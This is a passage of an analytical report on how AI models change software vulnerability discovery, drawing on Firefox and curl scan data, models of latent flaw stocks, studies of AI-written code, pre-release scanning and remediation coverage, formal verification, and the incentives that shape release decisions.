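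Other figures also suggest that findable flaws have not run out. *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026) reports that Firefox's developers were spending 27% of their effort on security fixes in November, up from about 10% a year earlier, and that Google fixed a record 429 flaws in Chrome in June. *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a newer model from OpenAI found 81 previously unreported flaws in Firefox. If all 81 were already in the code in April, there were at least 352 flaws for Mythos Preview to find, and the 271 it found were at most 77% of them.

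### Repeated scans of curl

The curl project has a longer history with AI scanners. In October 2025 its maintainers finished working through 809 possible problems that two AI tools, ZeroPath and AISLE, had reported. About 15% were real. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*, wrote that the easy fixes were mostly done and that he saw "a diminishing return". Three later searches, each of which came after many others, seem to support him:

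| Search | Date (2026) | Issues reported as possible flaws | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | May | 5 | 1 |
| Engineer from Trail of Bits, probably with OpenAI's models | June | 22 | 1 within a week |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner | November | 45 | 5 |

The June figures come from Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, and the November figures come from Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*. All six flaws from May and November were low severity.

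The project's totals show no such decline. The release that followed the Mythos Preview scan fixed 18 vulnerabilities, then a record. AISLE, whose tool found six of them, says Stenberg's post about the disappointing scan prompted many other researchers to look for flaws. Stenberg (2026) lists nine vulnerabilities for the next release, in September, and 22 for the October release. The September figure is low partly because the maintainers accepted no reports in July. By mid-November they had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, about a third of all those confirmed in the project's 30-year history.

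If $\alpha$ were 3, as for a fuzzer, the sixth month would have brought less than a hundredth as many of these finds as the first, whereas with the bounty hunters' 0.4 it would have brought about half as many. The releases look much more like the second case, but we can't estimate $\alpha$ from them, because the model assumes a constant amount of searching. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The pressure* that in May reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, which suggests that searching had increased. A constant number of finds from more searching could mean that flaws are getting scarcer.

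Both patterns make sense if each tool eventually stops finding new flaws and the next one finds different flaws. The bounty hunters' $\alpha$ of 0.4 describes a crowd of people with different skills, any one of whom might run out of finds much sooner. The same may be true of AI models and the different ways people set them up. Mythos Preview found little in curl after three other AI tools had been through it, yet AISLE's tool then found more. Stenberg's "diminishing return" of October 2025 probably described two tools accurately but didn't show how many flaws were left.

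A scan that finds no flaws of a given type may have missed some. Mythos Preview's report on curl in May listed no memory-safety flaws, which are errors in how a program handles memory. In October, according to Stenberg, Anthropic's OSS Scanner found one in code that the May scan had covered. It was the first in curl since 2023 that the maintainers rated as high severity. Unless someone introduced the flaw after May, Mythos Preview had missed it.

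Fixing flaws can also lead researchers to find more. Stenberg says that whenever the project announces new flaws, many researchers give them to AI models and ask the models to find similar mistakes elsewhere or gaps in the fixes. This can temporarily raise the discovery rate even as the supply of flaws shrinks.

### Serious flaws and trivial ones

Whether findable flaws run out may depend on how serious they are. In his October talk, Stenberg said that new findings in curl tended to be less serious. Of the 45 claims from OSS Scanner in November, the maintainers classed 36 as ordinary bugs with no effect on security. They confirmed 11% as vulnerabilities, down from the 15–16% that Stenberg (2026) reported for the spring in *High-Quality Chaos*. The share fell partly because the maintainers now reject some unlikely problems that they would once have accepted.

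They raised the standard because they saw no end to such problems. Programmers can combine curl's options in almost infinitely many ways, and AI models keep finding combinations that behave unexpectedly but that nobody is likely to use. Lohn and Jackson's assumptions fit these flaws well, because the supply is practically unlimited, attackers gain little from any one flaw, and each report takes up the maintainers' time. More creative search of this kind leaves defenders worse off unless they refuse to treat the results as vulnerabilities.

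Serious flaws are more likely to run out. There are fewer places where a mistake can give an attacker control of a program, and developers can remove whole classes of mistake at once. The Mythos Preview report listed no memory-safety flaws in curl and attributed this partly to protections of this sort. The high-severity flaw found in October shows that this result was too optimistic, but one such flaw after a year of intense searching is still weak evidence for a large remaining supply.

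### Chauvin's 70–80%

Chauvin makes the boldest estimate, guessing that the search for severe flaws is 70–80% complete. He infers that no future model will find as many latent flaws as Mythos Preview did.

Chauvin gives two main reasons. Nobody had ever searched most of this code for vulnerabilities, so the easy ones were still there for Mythos Preview to find. Severe flaws also tend to be superficial. They can be very difficult to exploit, but someone looking for mistakes will often spot one on reading the right lines. He makes exceptions for three kinds of flaw: the use of memory after a program has released it, errors that depend on the exact timing of events, and weaknesses in cryptographic protocols. He is least sure about the last, and he considers it reasonable to believe that each new generation of models will find subtler flaws.

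The high-severity flaw in curl falls under his first exception, so it doesn't contradict his reasoning. But it was the most serious flaw anyone had found in curl in three years, which suggests that the exceptions matter.

The Firefox figures also suggest that Chauvin's estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. If Mythos Preview's 180 high-severity finds were three-quarters of the severe flaws in Firefox, 60 remained. Five months later, the September list alone contained more than 30 flaws that Mozilla rated critical, more than half of that remainder. The comparison is rough, because some of these flaws may have come from newer code and because the remainder would be larger than 60 if one also counted the severe flaws that earlier tools had found, as Chauvin does.

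For curl, the share of flaws found depends heavily on what one counts. The project had published 188 vulnerabilities by May, and its next three releases added 49. If all 49 were already in the code by May, then all the people and tools that had searched curl had found at most 79% of its flaws by then, which is within Chauvin's range. Mythos Preview's scan found one of the 49, or 2%. Neither figure is a fair test of an estimate about severe flaws, because few of these were severe. The 79% will also fall each time someone finds another flaw that was already there in May.

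Mythos Preview itself had also not run out of flaws to find. By late May it had reported 6,202 possible flaws of high or critical severity in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed the severity of 62%. Anthropic was still scanning and expected the number to rise. Chauvin may still be right about code that people have already reviewed, but these results are a reason not to extend his estimate to software in general.

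### What would settle the question

Monthly counts of published flaws can't show whether the supply is running out, because they also depend on how much people search, what counts as a flaw and how much new code there is. A better test would have each new model search the same version of a program with the same budget, and would count only new flaws that the maintainers confirm as severe. Plotting finds against effort would give $\alpha$ for each model, and comparing models would show whether a better one finds many more flaws after earlier models' finds have slowed.

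If successive models found 100, 30 and 9 new flaws, and each later model found 30% as many as the one before, the total would level off at about 143. Counts of 100, 90 and 95 would show no sign of a limit. Firefox's counts of 22, 271 and 81 don't show whether its supply of findable flaws is running out, because the three searches used different amounts of effort on different versions of the code.

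Another test uses the overlap between two independent searches, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some and seeing how many they catch again. If one search finds $n_1$ flaws, the other $n_2$, and $m$ are the same, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

If two searches each find 100 flaws and have 80 in common, the estimated total is 125, but if they have only 20 in common, it is about 500. This method underestimates the total when both searches favour the easy flaws. In the earlier example with 50 easy flaws and 50 hard ones, each side finds 50 and they have 34 in common, which gives an estimate of 74 instead of 100. Running the same model twice makes the underestimate worse, because the estimate leaves out flaws that the model can never find.

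The curl project already publishes much of the data needed for a simpler check. Its advisories list the versions each flaw affects, so anyone can work out which flaws confirmed since May were in the code that Mythos Preview scanned. Repeating this count after each release would show whether serious old flaws are becoming rarer. It would also separate them from flaws in newer code, which can keep the total high even after the old ones run out.

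## How new software adds new flaws

Defenders could find every flaw in today's software and still have more to find next month, because developers keep changing programs and writing new ones. AI models speed up both finding flaws and writing code.

### The stock of latent flaws

Older models of flaw discovery mostly describe a fixed pool that searchers gradually drain. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, lets the pool refill:

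$$\frac{dU}{dt} = \eta - d - \chi$$

Here $U$ is the number of latent flaws, $\eta$ is the introduction rate, and $d$ is the number of flaws defenders find per month. $\chi$ is the number that disappear undiscovered each month because someone rewrites or retires the code containing them. Faghani assumes that $d$ is proportional to $U$, so $d = \lambda U$, where $\lambda$ is the fraction of latent flaws that defenders find per month. The same search therefore finds half as many flaws when half as many remain.

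Leaving $\chi$ aside for now, the stock stops changing when $\eta = \lambda U$, which gives a steady state of

$$U^* = \frac{\eta}{\lambda}.$$

In this model, defenders always end up finding flaws as fast as new ones arrive, even with poor tools. Better tools reduce the number of flaws still waiting to be found.

Suppose a program has 1,000 latent flaws, developers add 10 a month, and defenders find 1% of the remaining flaws each month. Defenders then find 10 a month, and the total stays constant. If a new AI model lets them find 10% a month instead, they find 100 in the first month. As fewer flaws remain, they find fewer each month, about 38 in the twelfth and 18 in the twenty-fourth. Eventually the total levels off at 100, and defenders again find 10 a month. Faghani likewise distinguishes between the temporary surge from clearing old flaws and the permanent flow from new ones.

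If developers also start adding ten times as many flaws, they add 100 each month and defenders find 100. The stock stays at 1,000, so the gain disappears. Defenders also permanently have ten times as many flaws to fix each month.

Both cases begin with a month of 100 finds, so a record month is little help in telling which one is happening. The difference appears only in later months, when finds fall in one case but not in the other.

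The stock of latent flaws also affects how many zero-days attackers have. Suppose attackers find 0.1% of the latent flaws a month, a tenth of the defenders' rate, and lose each one when a defender finds it. Once the stock is stable, they know about 9% of it, or 91 of the 1,000 flaws. If the same AI model makes both sides ten times faster at finding flaws, attackers still know 9%. That is 9 flaws if the stock has fallen to 100, but 91 if the introduction rate has also risen tenfold. So when both sides improve equally, the long-run number of zero-days is proportional to the stock, which grows with the introduction rate and shrinks as defenders' tools improve.

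These numbers are only illustrative, and Faghani's simulations also use synthetic data. The model assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, which makes the results look better for defenders. If the new tool is no better than the old one at finding one in ten of the new flaws, the stock of flaws settles at 190 instead of 100, and more than half of those are the hard-to-find kind.

The stock of flaws can also change slowly. If 1% of flaws are removed each month, the stock takes almost six years to move halfway to its new level after the introduction rate changes. Software that few people search could therefore accumulate new flaws for years before anyone noticed.

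### How much more code there is

The introduction rate is the product of three factors:

$$\eta = \text{new code} \times \text{flaws per unit of code} \times \text{share that escapes checks before release}.$$

For example, developers who write 100,000 lines of code a month with one flaw per 5,000 lines produce 20 flaws each month. If their checks catch half, 10 reach users.

The amount of new code has clearly grown, although the available measures are crude. One measure is the number of commits, or saved changes to a project, on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* reports 7.4 billion commits a month, six times as many as a year earlier. *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* (Campbell, 2026) reports a doubling between spring and August, so growth seems to have sped up during 2026.

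AI agents account for much of this. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests (proposals to merge a change into a project) in March and of more than 40% in September. The number of pull requests drafted by agents rose about sixfold, to 110 million. These figures imply that the total number of pull requests more than doubled in six months, and that the number begun by people may have increased too.

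A sixfold increase in commits doesn't mean that six times as much software is in use, because agents may save their work more often than people do, and many projects on GitHub have no users. The security company Black Duck (2026) examined 947 commercial codebases and found that the average number of files had grown by 74% in a year. Some of that growth may come from a different mix of customers, and some of the files probably belong to existing open-source components. The increase in new code that reaches users could fall between these two figures or outside them.

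Estimates of AI's share of new code vary even more:

- Companies give the highest figures. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) cites press reports that put the share at up to 30% at Microsoft in April 2025 and at 75% of new code at Google a year later.
- *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) counted commits that carry an agent's signature. In the projects it tracked, these rose from 1.6% of activity in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. The method misses code that someone generated with AI and committed under their own name.
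- *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) looked for traces of agents in projects started after August 2025. It found them more than twice as often as an earlier study had in its sample, and saw strong signs that it was still missing some.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, tried to recognise AI-written code by its style. In the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects, they classed between 25% and 45% of files as AI-written, depending on the language. These figures deserve little weight, because in tests the detector was right only 72% of the time, which means it labelled about 29% of human-written files as AI-written. A project with no AI code would score in the same range. For two of the four groups of languages, the detector also found a peak in AI use in the third quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The detector's errors also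 undermine the finding that AI introduces a larger share of flaws than it fixes.

### Borrowed code

Programs also grow by taking in other people's code. A dependency is an outside component that a program needs to run, and it often brings in further dependencies. The Linux Foundation's *State of AI Impact on Software Security and Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of 308 people who work on security in companies and open-source projects. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) reports that 60% said AI coding tools had increased the number of dependencies in their code, while 16% said the opposite. Teams reviewed the dependencies of their dependencies only about half the time.

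Adding a dependency spreads its existing flaws to more systems. In the risk formula, this raises the expected number of attacks per flaw rather than the number of flaws. Shared code also has an advantage, because one fix can serve everyone who uses it. But users still have to install the fix, and only 44% of respondents felt prepared for the extra maintenance that frequent updates bring.

In the survey, 58% of respondents also said they were shipping code faster than security staff could review it. This is opinion rather than measurement, and it was reported in a post by the chief executive of ActiveState, one of the survey's sponsors. But security staff probably know whether they have reviewed the code.

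### Flaws in AI-written and human-written code

More code need not mean more flaws if AI models make fewer mistakes per line than human programmers. The most commonly cited studies can't show whether they do. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) summarises two of them. In one, 45% of AI-written samples failed security tests, and newer and larger models did no better. The other found a detectable weakness in 12.1% of files. There is no comparable figure for human programmers alongside either result.

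In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) took 787,562 functions (small, self-contained pieces of a program) from more than 34,000 open-source projects and had AI models from three families write their own versions from each function's written description. They then used an automatic scanner to search both the originals and the AI versions for insecure patterns.

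| Language | Human | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

Each percentage is the share of functions with at least one security finding. The AI models did worse than people in Python and much worse in Java. The models' functions were about half as long, so the difference per line is even larger. In C the shares were similar, and the code written by people had the most high-severity findings, with 13,565 compared with 5,941 to 11,491 for the AI models. Qwen's share in C is low partly because the scanner can't find flaws in code too garbled for it to read.

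The test put the AI models at a disadvantage. They worked from a short description, without seeing the rest of the project, and nobody reviewed their code. The human code came from real projects, where others could correct it. The models were also old by 2026 standards. Improta and colleagues also tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 of the most error-prone tasks, and the scanner flagged security problems in about a third of them. Because they chose these tasks for their difficulty, the result doesn't show how the model does on ordinary code.

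Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, studied AI-written code that developers had kept. They searched GitHub for comments crediting an AI tool and matched each piece of code with human-written code of similar size from the same project, written before the project's first known use of AI. The AI-written code had 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines, and the human-written code had 13.56. Many of these alerts concern harmless things such as unused code. The rates of high-risk alerts were almost identical, at 0.514 per 1,000 lines for AI-written code and 0.520 for human-written code.

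The two studies contradict each other on individual languages. Mao and colleagues found fewer high-risk alerts in AI-written Python and Java than in human-written code, and more in C. Improta and colleagues found the reverse in all three languages. Human review could explain why AI-written Python and Java look better in real projects than in a laboratory, but not why AI-written C looks worse. The studies used different scanners, which may explain more of the differences between languages than who wrote the code.

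The study of real projects is the better guide to what reaches users, and it suggests that AI-written code has about as many serious flaws per line as human-written code. But it probably makes AI look better than it is, because it leaves out projects that AI wrote from the start, which have no earlier human code to compare against. Those projects are the most likely to have had no competent review. AI-written code also needed more follow-up changes over the next 90 days and was slightly more likely to need a fix. On the other hand, the sample ends in December 2025, so it doesn't cover the models of 2026.

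In Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, the security expert Bruce Schneier considered AI-written code "generally filled with vulnerabilities" as of April 2026, both because the models wrote insecure code and because many of the people using them didn't understand security. *Securing AI-Generated Code* adds that developers tend to trust AI-written code too much and skip the review. Schneier also points out that a model that can find flaws can help train models to avoid them, which is a reasonable argument that AI models will come to write safer code than people do.

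If flaws per line stay the same, the number of new flaws rises in proportion to the volume of code. In the example with 1,000 flaws, a sixfold increase in code would raise the introduction rate from 10 to 60 a month. With discovery ten times better, the stock would settle at 600 instead of 100. If code grew by only 74%, it would settle at 174. Both are below the original 1,000, but sixfold growth would erase more than half of the reduction from better discovery. To offset that growth entirely, developers would have to cut the share of flaws that escapes their checks from a half to about a twelfth.

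### Programs that don't last

Schneier expects people to have AI write some programs when they need them and to delete them afterwards. He calls this "instant software" and thinks it will be harder to attack than ordinary software, because it exists in one place, outsiders usually can't get a copy to study, and any flaws disappear when it is deleted.

The stock equation shows how much the last point could matter. If people retire a fraction $\rho$ of the code each month, then $\chi = \rho U$ and the steady state becomes

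$$U^* = \frac{\eta}{\lambda + \rho}.$$

Suppose instant software adds 100 flaws a month, and defenders find and fix only 1% of the existing flaws each month because hardly anyone looks for them. If people kept every program forever, the number of unfixed flaws would grow to 10,000. If they deleted programs after a month on average, it would stay at about 100. Each of these flaws would also put only one user or organisation at risk, whereas a flaw in a popular library endangers everyone who uses it.

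Schneier acknowledges that much instant software will stay on networks for a long time. A script that someone wrote to use for one afternoon can easily end up processing a company's invoices for years. People may also upload their programs to shared libraries, where attackers can study them.

It will sometimes be worth attacking a program that has only one user. Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that many badly defended companies have been safe mainly because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. AI makes each additional attack cheaper, so these companies can no longer count on being too small to attack. The same reasoning applies to custom software. Even without the code, attackers can cheaply use an AI model to probe a program that is reachable from the internet. Instant software is therefore safest when it is short-lived and outsiders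 can't reach it.

### Rewriting and retiring old code

AI also makes it cheaper to replace old code, which removes flaws without anyone having to find them. This helps most where few people are searching for flaws. In the original example, retiring 1% of the code a month would cut the stock of flaws from 1,000 to 500. Once defenders find 10% of the flaws a month, the same rate of retirement lowers the stock only from 100 to 91.

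Much of the hope for rewriting concerns programs in C, which leaves the programmer to manage memory. In the human-written C that Improta and colleagues scanned, 71% of the security findings concerned code that might read or write past the end of the memory set aside for it. A memory-safe language such as Rust rules out most memory errors by design, and Murphy and Stone cite a 2025 proposal to have AI convert programs to such a language automatically.

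Rewriting code brings new mistakes, though. Suppose a C program started with 100 flaws, and a rewrite in a safer language would have just as many, except for the 71% that the language prevents. The rewrite would have 29 flaws, which is a big improvement if nobody has ever searched the old program. But if defenders have already found and fixed 80 of the old flaws, only 20 are left, and the rewrite has more flaws than the old program until people have searched it too. Murphy and Stone note that smaller changes, even security improvements, can also introduce vulnerabilities.

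The best candidates for rewriting are therefore old programs that few defenders have examined. Many belong to what Murphy and Stone call "trailing-edge organizations", which depend on old software, have too few security staff and are slow to install patches. Others run on cheap connected devices, which Schneier notes often have no security team. Cheaper new code helps only if someone is responsible for the old program and can test and install its replacement.

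## Fixing flaws before software is released

The rate at which new flaws enter released software depends partly on how many flaws developers miss, and AI models can reduce that number by searching code before anyone uses it. Anthropic expects defenders to gain the long-run advantage by using models "to fix bugs before new code ever ships".

### What an early fix avoids

If the developer fixes a flaw before release, it never exposes users, nobody has to install a patch, and attackers can't learn about the flaw from a published fix. Rescorla's case against looking for flaws doesn't apply, because $C_{pub}$, the cost of attacks once a flaw is public, is zero for such a flaw. Finding it is therefore worthwhile even if an attacker would probably have missed it, as long as the search and repair don't cost too much.

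Early fixes also do something that better searching after release can't. In Faghani's stock model, the number of flaws that need a patch each month settles at the introduction rate, however good the search is. Take the earlier example in which developers write 20 flaws a month and their checks catch half:

| Situation | Flaws reaching users per month | Latent flaws in the long run | Flaws needing a patch per month |
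|---|---|---|---|
| Checks catch 50%, defenders later find 10% a month | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Checks catch 50%, defenders later find 20% a month | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Checks catch 90%, defenders later find 10% a month | 2 | 20 | 2 |

Searching twice as well after release halves the pool of flaws that attackers can use as zero-days but doesn't change the number of n-days. Better checks before release cut both by four-fifths. If AI makes it easy to turn a patch into an exploit, the last column and the developer's own search both become more important.

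In closed software, usually only the developer can see the unreleased code. Open-source code is often public while people are still writing it, so attackers can scan it too, but few users are running it yet. Murphy and Stone give the example of SQLite, a widely used database engine, where Google used AI to find a flaw that human reviewers had missed. It was fixed before the code was released.

### A search with a deadline

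The developer has to finish searching by the ship date, while attackers can start then and continue for years, so speed is more valuable before release than after. Lohn and Jackson's formula gives a rough estimate of the difference. If the product ships in week 5, their bounty hunters find about 16 flaws, their more creative AI system finds 23, and their AI system that is ten times faster but no more creative finds 65. Speed quadruples the total, while creativity raises it by less than half. Over a year, speed also quadruples the total, but creativity nearly triples it.

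A tool's creativity still matters after release, because attackers can use a more creative tool to look for flaws that a faster one missed. They can also use newer models than the developer had before release. Developers therefore have to keep scanning old versions that people still use.

Many online services release new code several times a day, so any search for vulnerabilities has to fit into the minutes or hours between a programmer proposing a change and a colleague approving it.

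### Scanning during development

*Vulnerability Research*, a guide for programmers from the software company Software Mansion, recommends starting with automatic checks that need few resources, such as comparing a program's dependencies with lists of known flaws and searching its code for familiar insecure patterns. It then recommends using AI to find flaws that these checks miss.

Developers can run an AI scan at three points. OpenSSF (2026) advises them to evaluate every proposed change before merging it. This scan can be quick because the change is usually small, but the model also needs the surrounding code, since a new line that looks harmless may be dangerous in combination with an old one. A scan of the whole program before release can catch problems that arise from several changes together. Dependencies need their own scan, and Anthropic has committed to scanning any open-source package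 it adopts. A developer who finds a flaw in someone else's package may have to wait for its maintainers to fix it, ship a private fix or do without the package.

The same model finds different flaws on different runs, so OpenSSF advises repeating scans, with several approaches, until they find nothing more that is useful. If each run independently found 60% of the flaws, three runs would miss about 6%. In practice they miss more, because the model can't find some flaws no matter how many times it is run.

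OpenSSF also recommends finding possible flaws and confirming them in separate steps, because an AI agent doing both at once often dismisses real flaws. After each repair, developers should add an automated test that fails if the same mistake returns.

Developers have published very little about how much computing this work takes, but staff time seems to be the tighter limit. Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026) draws on work with security teams and concludes that searching is now easy to run in parallel, while checking, sorting and patching the results holds teams up. Even a fairly accurate scanner can create a lot of work. If a team makes 1,000 changes a month and the scanner raises a false alarm on 5% of them, checking those alarms at an hour each takes 50 hours a month.

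False-alarm rates vary widely. Reviewers found that 90.6% of the serious-looking reports they checked from Mythos Preview's open-source scans were real flaws, while curl's maintainers confirmed 11% of the reports from OSS Scanner.

Companies that scan their own code with AI report finding many flaws. Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview, including 400 of high or critical severity, and its team considered the model's false-alarm rate better than human testers'. Oracle reported finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributes that speed largely to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure.

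All these figures come from the company that sells the models, and none separates flaws caught before release from flaws in software already released. They are good evidence that a developer can quickly find and fix many flaws in code it controls, but much weaker evidence that fewer flaws now reach users.

### Known flaws that ship anyway

Finding a flaw before release helps only if someone fixes it in time. Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, argues that this step now limits security more than the search does, and proposes measuring it when a company decides to release a product:

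$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{vulnerabilities remediated}}{\text{vulnerabilities identified}}$$

A flaw counts as identified once someone has confirmed it, removed any duplicate reports and linked it to the release in question. It counts as remediated only if the shipped product no longer contains it. A workaround that makes the flaw harder to reach doesn't count. Sistany uses "residue" to mean the flaws that remain, all of which the company knows about.

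Coverage fits into the introduction rate. If a developer finds a share $f$ of the flaws and fixes a share $c$ of those, the share that reaches users is

$$1 - fc.$$

Suppose a new version has 100 flaws and the team has time to fix 50. If a scanner finds 50, the team can fix them all, so coverage (the share of found flaws that get fixed) is 100%, and the other 50 flaws ship. If a better scanner finds 90, coverage drops to 56%, and 50 flaws still ship. The better scanner only lets the team choose which 50 of the 90 to fix.

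That choice could be worth a lot if the team fixed the most dangerous flaws first, but Sistany expects teams to fix the easy ones. A flaw is hard to fix when it lies in the design or when much of the system depends on the faulty part, and these properties often make it valuable to an attacker too. If the 50 easy flaws would each cause one unit of harm and the other 40 known flaws would each cause three, fixing the easy ones would cover 56% of the known flaws but remove only 29% of the harm from all known flaws.

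The bias has exceptions. Sistany points out that a memory error in code that reads files from strangers is usually easy to fix and very useful to attackers. Such flaws are also the most important kind in browsers, so the bias may be weak there and stronger in large business systems. Sistany argues for the bias from how teams sort their work and has no data on how strong it is.

Confirmed flaws that remain unfixed create a risk of their own, because a company that scans thoroughly ends up with a list of them. That list is more useful to a thief than the source code. Sistany points out that companies often keep it in the same tracking system as routine work, under the same access controls.

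Some companies justify shipping a known flaw by arguing that few people could exploit it. Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products, formally allows this. Evaluators score how much time and expertise an attack would take, and can certify a product if the attackers it is meant to resist couldn't exploit its remaining flaws. AI models reduce the time and expertise needed. Evaluators review a certificate when the product changes or the certificate expires, but not when attacks become easier.

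Coverage is easy to manipulate. A second developer with the same 100 flaws could scan half as much of the program, find 45 flaws and fix them all. Its coverage would be 100%, compared with the first developer's 56%, but it would ship 55 flaws instead of 50. Sistany proposes publishing the scan's scope and settings next to the ratio, so that buyers can see when coverage rose because the developer scanned less. Probably only a small group of buyers would understand the settings well enough to notice.

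No software maker publishes its coverage at release, so Sistany can't show whether coverage is high, low or falling. The closest substitute is Verizon's data on organisations installing patches. These organisations fully fixed 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. Sistany accepts that installing patches is a different decision with different costs. The data show that people who know about a dangerous flaw often leave it open, but are weak evidence of how developers behave before release.

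The claim that cheaper patches won't help much is also weaker for a new product that hasn't been released. Sistany lists the expensive parts of a repair as working out what else the fix affects, testing for new faults, adapting the fix to older versions, scheduling a release and getting customers to upgrade. Sistany notes elsewhere in the paper that a new product has no older versions to adapt the fix to and no customers to upgrade. Writing and testing the patch therefore make up more of the cost before release, so an AI model that does both reliably could raise coverage considerably.

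### Proving that a kind of flaw is absent

Software can still contain flaws after scanning stops finding them. Formal verification gives a stronger result, a mathematical proof that a program always behaves in a stated way. Someone first writes a model of the machine the program runs on and a specification of exactly what the program must or must not do. A person or an AI then writes the proof, and a small program called a proof checker checks each step. Users have to trust the checker, the model and the specification, but not whoever wrote the proof.

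In October 2026 Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented such proofs, made with the verification company Theorem, for 123 open-source libraries. The libraries are all in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. Each fuzz test enters a library at one entry point. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the researchers turned these tests into statements about every possible input under 64 megabytes. For each of 239 entry points, the proof had to show that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs and patched some bugs it found, a few of which had gone undetected for years. The work took a few weeks and, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of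 Proofs* (2026), produced 180 million lines.

For years, this kind of proof took too much work for most projects. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel designed for high security, took 20 person-years. But the seL4 proofs establish that the kernel does what its specification requires, which is much more than the absence of crashes. Proofcraft (2026), the company that maintains the proofs, completed another in August for AArch64, a common type of processor. It establishes that the kernel stops one application from learning another's information without permission. Comparing the AI results with those 20 person-years therefore overstates the gain from AI, but proving even the absence of crashes for 123 libraries in weeks is a huge advance.

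The new proofs have several limits:

- They cover the chosen entry points and nothing else in the libraries. Because they started from fuzz tests, they share the gaps in those tests, which is where attackers prefer to look.
- They assume a program that does one thing at a time, a fixed amount of memory, and a simplified model of the Linux operating system.
- They concern programs compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor that is much less common than x86, which most desktop computers and servers use.
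- The 123 libraries are the successes. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for targets it could not prove.

The processor is probably the easiest limit to remove. Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) describes a proof that its developers believe is the first published one to cover a complete Linux program on x86 processors. They also used AI models, guided by human experts.

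Logic bugs are harder to rule out because the program runs smoothly but breaks an unwritten rule, for example by showing one customer another customer's invoices. A proof that the program never crashes doesn't exclude them. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of having AI models search for such bugs, and the simplest worked best. Proving that a program has none requires someone to write the rule down, and they may write down the wrong one. Tolmach and Klaus's *The proof is in the spec* (2026), from a verification company, argues that specifications and models have become the bottleneck now that AI does much of the proving. Sistany makes a similar point about design mistakes. If the designers trust a component they shouldn't, and the specification contains the same assumption, the proof will succeed despite the mistake.

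Despite these gaps, a proof can rule out memory errors in a verified entry point, which a scan cannot do. If the proof's assumptions hold, even next year's model will find none there. Developers also no longer have to decide at each deadline which of these errors to leave in. However, if a proof fails close to a deadline, the team may weaken the specification until the proof passes. Sistany recommends reviewing changes to a specification as carefully as changes to code.

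The best early candidates for formal verification are small programs that many others depend on. astrangeattractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes verifying widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as a lower-risk but still expensive investment. For larger programs, it recommends combining verification with other defences.

### Who pays for a late release

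A developer that delays a release to fix flaws bears the whole cost of the delay, while its customers bear most of the harm from shipping on time. Suppose the delay costs $D$, the flaws would cause expected harm $H$, and the developer bears a share $s$ of that harm. If it considers only its own losses, it will delay only when

$$sH > D.$$

Suppose delaying a release to fix a flaw costs the developer $1 million, while releasing the software with the flaw causes $5 million in harm, of which the developer bears 10%. Shipping on time then saves the developer $500,000 but leaves society as a whole $4 million worse off. AI can reduce the cost of delay by speeding up scans and repairs. It can also increase the harm by making attacks cheaper, but the developer bears only a tenth of that increase.

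The share $s$ is often small. Murphy and Stone note that companies are rarely liable for what a breach costs consumers. Customers can't easily punish careless developers either, because they don't know which flaws a product contains, so a company that spends an extra month on repairs will struggle to charge more for its product.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of products that contain software, changes these incentives in two stages. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting in their products, including products already on the market. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. From 11 December 2027, they must also meet the Act's other requirements, which cover designing products securely and handling and patching vulnerabilities.

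Until then, a maker can ship a product with a flaw it has found and rated as serious, and the Act doesn't require it to report or fix the flaw so long as nobody exploits it. A compliance specialist objected to Sistany that makers will fix such flaws anyway to avoid a 24-hour emergency later. Sistany agrees that they will want to, but replies that they won't have more engineers to do it. Wanting to avoid emergencies may also lead makers to fix the shallow flaws that outsiders are likely to find and leave the deep ones for later. That tendency should weaken as AI models make deep flaws easier for outsiders to find.

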